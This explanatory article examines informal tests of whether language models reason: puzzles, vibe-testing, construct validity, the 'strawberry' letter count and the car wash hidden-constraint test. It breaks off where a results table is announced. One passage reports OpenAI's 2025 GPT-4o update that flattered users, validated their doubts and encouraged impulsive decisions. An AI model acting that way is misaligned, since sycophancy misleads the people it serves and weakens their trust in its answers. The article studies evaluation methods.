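# Informal Tests of Whether a Language Model Truly Reasons, and Why They Often Mislead

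## Informal tests of reasoning and how people use them

An informal test of reasoning is a question or short task that someone makes up to find out whether a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can reason or only produces text that looks like reasoning. Users, bloggers, software vendors and consultancies devise such tests. Most contain very few items, often just one. They usually lack control items (matched questions without the tricky feature, for which the right response is different), and their makers seldom decide how to score the answers before reading them. People use these tests to argue either that a model can reason or that it can't.

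*This is the BEST prompt* (London, 2024) gives a half-joking example. Three trainers, Kate, Britney and Harry, each enter three horses in a race. The winning horse earns its trainer nine points, the second eight, and so on down to one for the last. One of Harry's horses comes last. Two of Kate's finish so close together that it takes a photograph to separate them, and her third comes in further back. The trainers tie on points. Where did each horse finish?

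The nine scores add up to 45, so each trainer has 15. Harry gets 1 from his last horse and needs 14 from the other two, so they scored either 9 and 5 or 8 and 6. Kate has two neighbouring scores and a lower one, so she must have either 7, 6 and 2 or 6, 5 and 4. Only one combination avoids putting two horses in the same place. Harry has first, fifth and ninth, Kate has third, fourth and eighth, and Britney has the rest.

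After three chatbots failed the puzzle in early March 2024, London called it the definitive test of whether a model can reason, adding "not really" in brackets. Four days later, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave the correct finishing order, but its working was muddled. It gave ninth place nine points and assigned Britney the same three places it later gave Kate. London called the arithmetic "slightly spotty" but thought the model did seem to have reasoned its way through. In June he sent the same prompt to the same version of the model, which got it wrong, and he reinstated the test.

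### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text, a stage that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls pre-training. After this stage, the model has absorbed a lot of information but does not yet behave like an assistant.

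The assistant's habits come from post-training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the model further on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model write its own responses, rates them on criteria such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The assistant may therefore agree readily or list numbered steps out of habit, whatever the question contains.

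A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the program's choice of each token. With some randomness, a chatbot can answer the same question differently on two tries. At temperature zero, the program should choose the most likely token every time. London had set the temperature to zero but still got a right answer in March and a wrong one in June. He could only guess that Anthropic had changed some part of the surrounding software.

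Some newer models, known as reasoning models, write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without intermediate steps answered "sugar cube" and justified the choice line by line. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and chose coffee. Many chatbots come in both versions, so a report that "the chatbot" failed a question lacks important information unless the reader can tell which version was tested.

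### The five parts of a test

Every informal test consists of an item, a prompt, an answer, a judge and a conclusion, and any of them can go wrong. The item is the problem, here the horse race. The prompt is everything the model receives along with the problem, including the exact wording, any earlier conversation and any instructions about how to reply. London opened his with a greeting and a polite request for help. The answer is the text the model returns, in his case from one run at a time. The judge is whoever decides whether that text passes. London passed an answer that had the correct finishing order but faulty working, and a judge who marked the working would have failed it. The conclusion is what the tester claims based on the verdict, and London's, though made in jest, was about much more than horse races. When a newer Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failed the puzzle, he ruled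 that under his "personal guidelines" it was no smarter than Claude 3 Opus.

His item is an ordinary logic puzzle. Many testers prefer to build in a trap:

- A catch question leaves unstated the fact that decides the answer, as when someone with a dirty car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash a few steps away.
- A planted error is a deliberate mistake in a document, which the tester hands over to see whether the model objects.
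- Nonsense questions ask about things that do not exist or make no sense, so that the right response is to say so.
- With a false either-or choice, the tester offers two options and hopes that the model will reject the choice itself.
- A request to explain has the model put an idea, or its own earlier answer, into words, and the tester takes a good explanation as a sign of understanding.

### Vibe-testing

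Users call trying a model out and judging it by feel "vibe-testing", a term that covers far more than tests of reasoning. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) began their study of the practice, *From Feelings to Metrics*, with a survey of 51 volunteers recruited on social media, 82% of whom had vibe-tested a model. When asked what they look for in an answer, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their own way of working. 86% had come across a model that felt markedly different from what they expected based on its published scores on benchmarks, which are standardised tests. These figures describe enthusiasts, since 94% of the respondents were AI specialists or other technical people and nearly all used AI tools every day.

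Professionals do much the same. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on top of language models, and 12 described starting with vibe checks. One called them "irreplaceable". Only three could explain at all clearly what they did. One of the more systematic testers, who was working on a creative-writing assistant, ran the same kind of prompt for a cast of characters, read the lines aloud and recorded a score for each in a huge spreadsheet. She still said the result came down to vibes.

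Itzhak and colleagues studied how people vibe-test models by collecting 40 public comparisons from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news articles. They found that testers vary two things, which they call input and output dimensions. Input dimensions concern what the tester asks: the kind of task, its complexity, whether it has a real-life setting, whom the answer is for, how much the prompt leaves unsaid, how tightly it constrains the reply and whether it comes with reference material. Output dimensions concern how the tester judges the reply, and include correctness, clarity, tone, the mental effort of following it, consistency across repeated runs and how human it feels. The team chose the comparisons for variety, so they show the range of the practice but not how common any part of it is.

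The team then measured how much these choices matter. They invented four users, from a beginner student to an advanced developer, and rewrote short programming problems from existing benchmarks as each user might have phrased them. They also made neutral paraphrases, which changed the wording but added nothing about the user. Two models, GPT-5.1 and the older GPT-4o, answered each version. If only one model produced working code, that model won. Otherwise, other language models judged the two answers by that user's priorities. The table shows the share of problems on which GPT-5.1 won.

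| Prompt | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark wording | 9% | 16% | 63% | 88% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 8% | 19% | 70% | 95% |
| Rewritten for the user | 94% | 77% | 97% | 82% |

In the top row, only the judging criteria differ, yet GPT-5.1 loses heavily by the beginner's criteria and wins easily by the advanced developer's. The winner also flips down the first column, where the criteria stay fixed and the prompt changes. Paraphrasing the prompts hardly changed the result, so rewording alone does not explain the flip. In another match-up, Itzhak and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.1 tended to give terse solutions, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B wrote like a tutor. A beginner would presumably prefer the tutor's style, unless the prompt says that a beginner is asking. However, the beginner's preference between two sizes of the model Qwen3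 did not change at all.

The experiment behind the flip covers single coding questions and four invented users, and its rewrites changed length, context and requested style all at once. The preferences also came from model judges. Six graduate students checked a small sample, which the team had filtered for length and for agreement among the judges. On the original prompts, the students agreed with the model judges 89% of the time, but on the rewritten prompts agreement was low and the check was inconclusive. The human check therefore gives some support to the effect of the judge's criteria, while the effect of personal prompts might partly reflect the judging models' preferences.

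### What informal tests do well

The great advantage of informal tests is that testers can use the same work they want the model to do, which benchmarks often can't offer. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, points out that one popular benchmark asks which place appears in the title of a 1979 live album by Cheap Trick, and says he has no idea what a right answer shows. Practitioners who spoke to van der Maden and colleagues found the big benchmark suites "bordering on useless" for their own products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a general "evaluation gap" in which systems often do well in controlled tests but worse in real conditions, partly because some have trained on the test questions. A private question about the tester's own job avoids much of this problem and takes a few minutes.

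Informal tests can also reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The automated evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, after spending time with the model, had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later. It has since said that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. The episode is good evidence that an experienced user's unease can indicate a problem that the metrics miss. It is weaker evidence that such unease is reliable, because the testers had not identified flattery as the problem and OpenAI doesn't say how often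 a model felt off but turned out to be fine.

Repeating these tests makes them much more informative. Mollick asked several models ten times each to rate a dubious business idea, delivering guacamole by drone, on a scale of one to ten. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but the models differed widely from one another, which a single run could not have established. He thinks judging by vibes can be enough for an individual choosing a tool, but not for an organisation that will take the model's advice on thousands of decisions.

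### Is it useful, or does it reason?

All of these successes concern whether a model is good for a user's task. Tom's Guide's *I just gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude the same job interview* is a typical attempt to find out. The site had three chatbots write a cover letter and gave the round to Gemini for matching the job description almost point by point. A reader may prefer another letter, but the letter is what the user wants, and how the program produced it makes no difference to her.

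A handful of answers does much less to settle a different question, whether the model truly reasons. The claim that it does covers a process the tester cannot see and problems the tester never posed. Microsoft Research compares a model that does well on a public test to a student who has read the teacher's answer key, whose marks are real but don't show that the student can think the problems through. Luck or a habit from post-training could also produce a right answer. A wrong answer may not reflect poor reasoning either, since it could come from ambiguous wording or one unlucky run. A tester has to rule out these explanations before treating a score as a measure of reasoning. Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity.

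Enthusiasts are as ready as debunkers to judge a model without giving people the same test. In Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen offered three queries, about a novelist's prose, the prices of a painter's early works and the effect of trade policy on Knoxville, Tennessee. He concluded from the answers that OpenAI's model o3 beats humans "pretty much across the board", though he granted that simple questions could trick it. He was comparing the model with his impression of what experts can do, and no expert answered the same questions under the same conditions.

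The value of a test depends on more than the number of questions. The computer scientist Donald Knuth gave ChatGPT a 20-question exam in April 2023 and, as cusy's *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai* recounts, came away dismissive. Three years later, Knuth (2026) reported in *Claude’s Cycles* that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had spent several weeks on, and said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. This one problem is much better evidence of what a model can do than most test questions are, because an open problem has no known solution for the model to have memorised. The 2023 exam also tested a much weaker program.

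Researchers who agree about results of this kind still disagree about the process behind them. Interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that reasoning models work, but says that the steps they write out do not necessarily reflect what goes on inside them. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI maintains that the company's model reasons as a human would, but finds it more productive to talk about what models can do. Bubeck's approach is surely sensible for a user who has a cover letter to write. Mitchell's concern applies to work that nobody will check, because the user then has only the model's past successes to rely on and needs to know whether the process that produced them will also work on the new task.

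## What it would take for a test to measure reasoning

Psychologists call an unobservable property such as reasoning a construct. Since the 1950s, they have argued about what justifies inferring a construct from a test score.

### Construct validity

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Some tests are fairly easy to validate. An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks can compare their scores with their later work, and needn't care what blocks have to do with the job. A test of anxiety is harder to validate, because no single behaviour or set of questions is an agreed definition of anxiety. Two committee members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained how to validate such tests in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

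Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.) X could measure proneness to anxiety, but it could also measure academic ambition. If scores on X also correlate with fellow students' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with career aims, then anxiety is the better explanation. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of relations around a construct such as anxiety its nomological network, meaning a network of laws. Some of these laws have to involve something observable, or no result could count against the claim that X measures anxiety.

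Forty years later Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score, not to the test itself. London's horse race may be decent evidence that a model can solve ordering puzzles but poor evidence that it is smarter than another model. We therefore can't judge whether the race is a valid test until someone says what a pass would mean. The professional standards for testing likewise define validity as the support that evidence and theory give to an interpretation of scores for a particular use, as *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021) points out.

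Messick described two ways the interpretation of a test can go wrong. The test can be too narrow and miss important parts of the construct. It can also be affected by things unrelated to the construct that make it harder or easier for some test-takers. Difficult prose in a history exam lowers the marks of poor readers who know their history, and pupils who already know the passage in a reading test score higher than their reading ability warrants.

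The Spanish blogger Alvy (2025), in *Preguntas trampa para «ir a pillar» a los LLM*, published five quick trick questions for checking whether a new model is any better than the last. One asks whether 9.11 is greater than 9.9, another how many b's "blueberry" contains, and a third which of seven even numbers add up to 13. The other two are a well-known puzzle about probability and a scene from the film *Blade Runner*. Suppose a tester gives this list to several models and treats the number of right answers as a measure of reasoning. Psychologists would ask about several kinds of validity:

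- Face validity is whether the test looks as if it measures the construct. The question about even numbers does, but counting b's looks more like a spelling test.
- Content validity is how well the questions cover the construct. These five leave out most of what people call reasoning, such as planning or following a long argument.
- Convergent validity is whether scores agree with scores on other tests of the same construct. Models that do well on the list should also tend to solve London's horse race.
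- Discriminant validity is whether scores differ from scores on tests of other constructs. If a general-knowledge quiz ranks the models in the same order, the tester has no grounds for saying that the list measures reasoning in particular.
- Predictive validity is how well scores forecast later performance. If the tester then has the models check invoices, the ones with higher scores should miss fewer mistakes.

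Most informal tests are supported only by face validity, meaning that they look as if they measure reasoning, and this can be a poor guide. For example, *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites evidence that high scores on medical exam questions do not predict how well models handle real clinical records, even though an exam for doctors looks like an excellent test of whether a model is ready for medical work.

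### Three accounts of what validity requires

Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about what a tester has to show to establish that a test measures what it is meant to measure. Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* and applies them to tests of reasoning in language models.

On the causal account, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom defends, a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists in whoever takes the test and differences in reasoning cause the differences in scores. To establish this for a language model, researchers would presumably have to find a mechanism inside it that does the reasoning and show that it produces the answers. Freiesleben thinks this asks too much at present. Researchers who study the insides of models have mostly explained narrow behaviours, such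 as addition, and nothing as broad as reasoning.

Messick developed the inferential account, and Michael Kane refined it. It requires the tester to state the conclusion they want to draw from a score and defend each step towards it. Someone who wants to use puzzle scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms would need evidence that the puzzles are relevant to that task, and would also have to consider the consequences of choosing badly. Freiesleben objects that this account offers little help in working out what reasoning is.

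Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's nomological account, in which the tester first states what reasoning should and should not correlate with. His example uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human mental abilities, in which reasoning covers narrower tasks such as continuing a number sequence or drawing a conclusion from two premises. Reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. The tester builds a test for each narrow task, gives the tests to many models, combines the results into a reasoning score and checks whether the expected correlations appear. If they don't, either the tests or the theory could be at fault, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first.

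This approach has the advantage of giving the word "reasoning" a definite meaning without requiring proof that reasoning exists inside the model. It is also easier to carry out with models than with people, who tire of taking tests. Borsboom objects that correlations are never enough, however large. Freiesleben replies that they are at least necessary, because a real cause would produce them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns that a theory of human abilities may misdescribe language models because they work so differently from people. Freiesleben accepts that the network may need to change for models, but wants to start from the human one because users will understand "reasoning" in the human sense.

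Freiesleben's case is persuasive for researchers who want to describe and predict what models do. It will not satisfy a user who asks whether a model *truly* reasons, because that user is usually asking about causes, a question his network is designed to avoid.

### How well professional benchmarks do

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Of the benchmark articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 articles that two of them read, so figures that depend on judgement, such as the share of contested definitions,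 are approximate.

One example Bean and colleagues use is GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. They consider it generally valid as a measure of school maths, though they suspect some models had seen the questions in training. They are more cautious about interpreting it as a measure of "logical reasoning".

A reasoning benchmark should at least measure something different from a knowledge benchmark. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by comparing how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched those on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they matched each other. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, those that shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice, tended to rank models more similarly than those that shared a subject. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a general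 ability might raise a model's scores on everything. Reasoning and knowledge could therefore still be separate abilities, but these benchmarks don't distinguish them.

Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, has tried to put numbers on construct validity. His Oxford master's thesis, released in February 2026, uses factor analysis, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error:

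score = (L₁ × f₁) + (L₂ × f₂) + … + e

Each f is the model's level of one hidden ability, each L is how heavily the task draws on that ability, and e is the error. The analysis finds the values that best reproduce the pattern of scores across many models and tasks. Kearns analyzed the results of 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. In the standard analysis, one ability accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and this ability rose with model size. Kearns concluded that it was largely a stand-in for size.

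His version adds size to the equations and converts the scores to allow for guessing and the 100% ceiling. With it, he found three main abilities, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. He then hid each set of puzzles in turn and predicted its scores from the abilities estimated on the rest. His version predicted scores better than an existing method on 12 of the 19 sets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.637, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 64% of the time if the two methods were equally good).

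Kearns calls the abilities he identified construct valid as far as these puzzles can show, which seems generous because he interpreted them only after seeing which puzzles grouped together. Adding model size to the analysis doesn't seem to be what split the dominant ability, since he found almost the same three abilities when he converted the scores and left size out. The thesis is more useful for showing how much evidence a claim of construct validity needs. A person with one puzzle and three chatbots doesn't have enough data for this kind of analysis.

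### Three meanings of "reasoning"

Some disagreements about a test are really disagreements about a word. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks on others, while the other includes repressed hostility. The same evidence may convince the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and convince the first that it doesn't. People use "reasoning" for at least three constructs:

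- getting right answers to problems that need inference, however the model gets them
- getting the answers by a certain process, such as working through steps that follow from one another
- understanding the problem in a fuller sense, which includes grasping what the words are about and being able to use the same idea elsewhere

Fresh problems and an answer key are enough to test whether a model gets the right answers. Testing how it reaches them requires examining its steps or changing the problems so that shortcuts fail. Understanding is harder still to test, and philosophers dispute whether any behaviour could establish it.

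Testers often look for one thing and report another. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes how Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues had GPT-4 and two older models multiply numbers, then checked each step as well as the result. Sometimes the product was right even though the steps were completely wrong. Someone who saw only the product might have reported that the model knew how to do long multiplication.

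Ananya also describes the Winograd Schema Challenge, a benchmark for common sense. In one item, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and the model must identify whether "it" is the tree or the roof. A model could answer correctly without understanding trees or roofs, by choosing the likelier pairing of words, because people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. As a kind of control, Yanai Elazar and his colleagues altered such sentences until they made no sense. The model RoBERTa still chose the "right" answer at least 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. At least some of its success on the original benchmark therefore probably came from word associations.

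Sceptics make the same switch in the other direction. When Alvy asked GPT-5 which of the even numbers add up to 13, it correctly answered that none do, after handing the question to a slower reasoning model and writing a short program to try every combination. Alvy thought this was impractical, let alone a "sign of intelligence". The model had answered correctly, but he marked it down for its process without having said beforehand which processes would count. Trying every combination is clumsy, but it proves that no solution exists.

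### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

For a long time, chatbots couldn't say how many r's there are in "strawberry". Many users took this as proof that the models could not reason, since a child can count to three. The failure had much to do with the way language models receive text:

1. Before training a model, its developers build a vocabulary of tokens. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a large body of text and merges it into a new token. The program repeats this many times, until common words and parts of words have tokens of their own.
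2. When a user types "strawberry", the program splits the word into tokens from this vocabulary, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry". The split varies from model to model, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates with this very word.
3. The program replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, say 17, 402 and 9318.
4. The model looks up a long row of values for each number, which it learned in training, and does all its calculations with those values.

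The model can't tell from the number 9318 that "berry" has two r's. It can learn this only indirectly, for instance from training text that spells the word out, and it must then add the r in "str". A person reading the question sees the letters. In Messick's terms, the question is hard for the model for a reason that has little to do with inference. The difficulty does matter to someone who wants help with crosswords or serial numbers.

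Tokenization only partly explains models' errors on character-level tasks. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the length of English words. Without intermediate steps, the models were right 97.7% of the time when the word was a single token and 46.2% of the time when it took six or more. Longer words need more tokens and are harder to count anyway, so this result alone is weak evidence that tokenization causes the errors. Random strings of letters provide better evidence because they split into shorter tokens than English does, averaging about 1.9 characters instead of 3.2. Across all the models and tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons between English and random text showed a clear difference, and random text was easier in 23 of them. If familiarity were what mattered, English should have been easier. However, *CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy at counting a letter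 depended more on how often the letter occurred than on how the word split into tokens.

The model also has some access to the spelling. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, gave small models, most of them from 2024, 10,000 counting questions whose answer was always one, two or three. The models had to answer without intermediate steps and did about as well as random guessing. Yet a simple classifier could read the right count from the models' internal values, and some of the last stages of the calculation made the right answer less likely. Psychologists would call this a gap between competence and performance.

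The old failure showed that chatbots were unreliable at spelling and would confidently state a wrong count, but not that they were unable to draw inferences, because the question required hardly any.

Chatbots now generally count the r's in "strawberry" correctly, but when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, people reported that it miscounted the b's in "blueberry", although it gave Alvy the right answer. The models that Larni and colleagues tested are much smaller than the leading ones, and the larger of them mostly scored 90% or more on simple tasks such as finding a letter in a word or recognising a palindrome. But the best score any of them got was 6.75% when asked to copy out the characters between two given positions in a text of several hundred words.

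A right answer to how many r's are in "strawberry" is no better evidence about whether a model reasons than a wrong answer was. The question is now so famous that the model may have learned the answer, and a model that does count the letters has only shown that it can spell. Letting a model reason through intermediate steps doesn't reliably help with such tasks either. When Larni and colleagues turned on these steps in Qwen3.6-27B, its accuracy at recognising palindromes fell from 95.2% to 88.6%.

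## Questions with an unstated catch: the car wash test

On 15 February 2026, Kévin, a user of the social network Mastodon, asked four chat assistants a one-line question. He wanted to wash his car, and the car wash was 50 metres away. Should he walk or drive? All four told him to walk. The question spread quickly, and other people tried versions with distances from 100 feet to 100 metres.

The question doesn't state that the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such a fact a hidden constraint in *The Model Says Walk*. The short distance, meanwhile, is a cue to walk. Ordinary requests for advice can have the same structure, such as when someone asks whether to go to the nearest pharmacy and it can't fill their prescription.

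### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

Four days after the post, Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service, published a larger test. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models with no other instructions. Each had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. On a single try, 11 chose "drive" and 42 chose "walk". He then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time, 15 some of the time and 33 never.

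On the first try, Perplexity's Sonar chose to drive because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them would pollute more than a 50-metre drive. It made the same argument in all ten later runs but chose to walk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash anyway, then recommended walking. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was one of the five perfect scorers, while the larger and newer Gemini 2.5 Pro got four out of ten, which would be odd if the question measured reasoning.

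Many people objected that humans would fail too, so Opper had Rapidata, a company that collects human answers, put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". Wunderlich concluded that GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, was about as reliable as the average person. But GPT-5's 70% is how often one model was right over repeated tries, while 71.5% is the share of people who were right on a single try. Most of those people might be right every time and the rest wrong every time. Wunderlich also wrote that people had beaten 48 of the 53 models, but seven models scored above 71.5%, so people beat at most 46.

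The human figure is doubtful for other reasons too. Rapidata shows its questions inside mobile apps, where people can answer one instead of watching an advertisement, and Wunderlich says they had "two buttons and no time to think". Some of the 28.5% who said "walk" probably tapped without reading properly. Others may have read the question carefully and assumed that the car was already at the car wash, since people seldom ask how to get somewhere unless they have a real choice. If Rapidata had also asked about going 50 metres for a coffee, the share who said "drive" would have given a rough idea of how many were tapping at random.

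### What people made of the failures

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes two camps on social media. Sceptics took the models' failures as proof that they weren't intelligent, and one wrote, "Forget the Turing test if an LLM can't pass the car wash test." Defenders blamed the question, and one called it a "stupid and unclear example". The IBM researchers interviewed for the article took neither side. Chris Hay said that the failing models were typically small or had "thinking" switched off. Marina Danilevsky said that the question tests whether a model can work out what a user wants, and added that a chatbot that always asked for clarification would drive people crazy.

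The evidence for Hay's explanation is mixed. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, a re-test from May 2026, found that four versions of GPT-5 gave the same wrong answer, word for word, with thinking disabled. But in Opper's runs, Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice in ten tries, and Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right. The rest of the prompt also matters. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept answering "walk" unless the prompt structured its reasoning. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), an instruction that worked every time on its own worked at most 30% of the time inside a longer prompt.

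Whether the question is unclear depends partly on how much a listener should take for granted. *The Car Wash Test*, a blog post by a user who tried several chatbots, uses the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation to argue that the listener should assume the car is with its owner, because the speaker would have said so if it were somewhere unusual. Defenders of the models can appeal to Grice too, because he also expected speakers to have a point, and someone who has to take the car has no reason to ask. But ambiguity is a poor excuse for the answers Opper collected. A model that had allowed for the possibility that the car was already at the car wash could have included that in its answer, but according to Wunderlich, the wrong answers all praised walking such a short distance for being efficient and saving fuel.

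The same blogger counted failures against the models but dismissed the passes as having come "for the wrong reasons: thinking mode, live web access, or sheer verbosity". The complaint about web access is fair, since one version of Gemini already had information about the test from the web. But it is strange to hold thinking against a model in a test of reasoning.

### Why "drive" is not enough

A model may answer "drive" because it accounted for the need to bring the car, or because it learned that driving is the safe answer to any question about walking or driving. Li and colleagues separate these possibilities with a control item in which the user goes to the car wash to buy a gift card and doesn't need the car. A model that accounted for the car in the original question switches to "walk", while one that learned the safe answer still answers "drive".

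Two rates summarise a model's answers over many such pairs. The hit rate, pA, is how often the model picks the option that the constraint requires when the constraint applies. The false alarm rate, pR, is how often it picks that same option after an edit has removed the constraint. The difference between them is the model's selectivity:

S = pA − pR

A model that always gets both versions right has a selectivity of 1. One that always says "drive" has a hit rate of 1 and a false alarm rate of 1, so its selectivity is 0, the same as for a model that answers at random. Yet it would score 100% on a test made up only of car wash questions. (Psychologists often use a related measure, d-prime, for the same purpose.)

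The error that comes from leaving out control items can be worked out exactly. A fair score would average a model's accuracy on the two versions:

paired accuracy = ½ × (pA + (1 − pR))

A test without control items reports only pA. Subtracting the paired accuracy from it gives

pA − paired accuracy = ½ × (pA + pR − 1) = ½ × (pR − (1 − pA))

Here pR is how often the model applies a constraint that isn't there, which Li and colleagues call over-activation, and 1 − pA is how often it misses a constraint that is there, or under-activation. The ordinary test therefore inflates a model's score by half the amount by which over-activation exceeds under-activation.

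In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 had a hit rate of 0.916 and a false alarm rate of 0.306. Its paired accuracy was ½ × (0.916 + 0.694) = 0.805, so the ordinary score of 0.916 was 0.111 too high. This gap is half the difference between the false alarm rate and the miss rate of 0.084. The ordinary score would be too low for a model whose miss rate was higher than its false alarm rate.

### Changing the distance

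To find out how distance and constraint combine, Li and colleagues turned to seven models that anyone can download and run. Such models let a researcher read the exact probability of each possible next word. The team asked the question, made the model give its final answer at once and compared the two words:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A score of 0 means the two answers are equally likely. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ranged from +2.2, which means "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive", to +13.8. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six phrasings and averaged −2.4, which means "drive" is about eleven times as likely as "walk".

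The team repeated the question at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, for both the car wash and a trip to a coffee shop. For coffee, it makes sense to walk a short way and drive a long way. For the car wash, a model that based its answer on the constraint would favour driving equally at every distance, but none of the seven did. Their preference for walking to the car wash started lower than for coffee but weakened with distance in much the same way. The six models that had failed at 100 metres switched to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

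A model could pass without responding strongly to the constraint. On average, the constraint lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 10.1 and GPT-OSS-120B's by only 2.5, yet Qwen3-4B failed and GPT-OSS-120B passed. The results differed because Qwen3-4B favoured walking much more strongly to begin with. For coffee 10 metres away, Qwen3-4B scored +26.7 and GPT-OSS-120B +0.9, so a small drop was enough to switch GPT-OSS-120B to driving. Scores from different models aren't strictly comparable, because some models give more extreme probabilities than others whatever the question.

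The case against the six failing models is strong, because nobody who has noticed that the car must come along would walk 100 metres to the car wash but drive 3 kilometres. The case against GPT-OSS-120B is weaker, since it preferred driving at every distance and only the strength of the preference changed. A person might also be surer about driving 10 kilometres than 10 metres.

None of the models could write out intermediate steps, and their answers may differ when they can. When Opper had GPT-OSS-120B give its reasoning, it chose "drive" only once in ten tries, although the wording and distance also differed. One of the two scenarios Li and colleagues used to replicate the result is also flawed. A user with a flat tyre is going to a tyre shop 80 metres away, and they count "drive" as correct. But driving on a flat can ruin the wheel, and they cite it in their own list of hidden constraints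 as an example of a plan that won't work.

### One hundred matched pairs

Most commercial models return only text, so for a wider comparison Li and colleagues needed questions they could score from the answers alone. They had already written HOB (Heuristic Override Benchmark), a set of 500 prompts, but its control items were too loosely matched. In its car wash pair, for example, the first version mentions a road trip and the control mentions a friend's birthday. Differences like this could change the answer.

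They therefore built CORE-100, in which each of 100 scenarios loses its constraint through one small edit. In one, a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry. The two versions differ in length by a quarter of a word on average. Claude drafted the texts, and people decided which ones to keep:

1. Five trained raters judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios. Within a round, no rater saw two versions of the same scenario.
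2. Two auditors compared the versions side by side and checked that only the intended fact had changed.
3. A scenario survived if at least four of the five raters agreed on the better action, if they were confident and found the text natural enough, and if both auditors approved.
4. The team fixed each batch of surviving scenarios before any model answered it, and registered the analysis in advance.

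The screening removed scenarios whose constraint was open to dispute, such as one that wrongly assumed household bleach can't be used in a swimming pool. The team lowered the required naturalness score from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale because none of the scenarios that passed the other checks reached 4. Fifteen scenarios failed even after a rewrite, including one with the same label as HOB's car wash question, so that question apparently isn't in the final set. This slightly supports the people who called the question unclear, though the problem may have been in its control version.

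Ten models answered each question seven times in July 2026, choosing between two labelled options. The table gives their hit rates, false alarm rates and selectivity.

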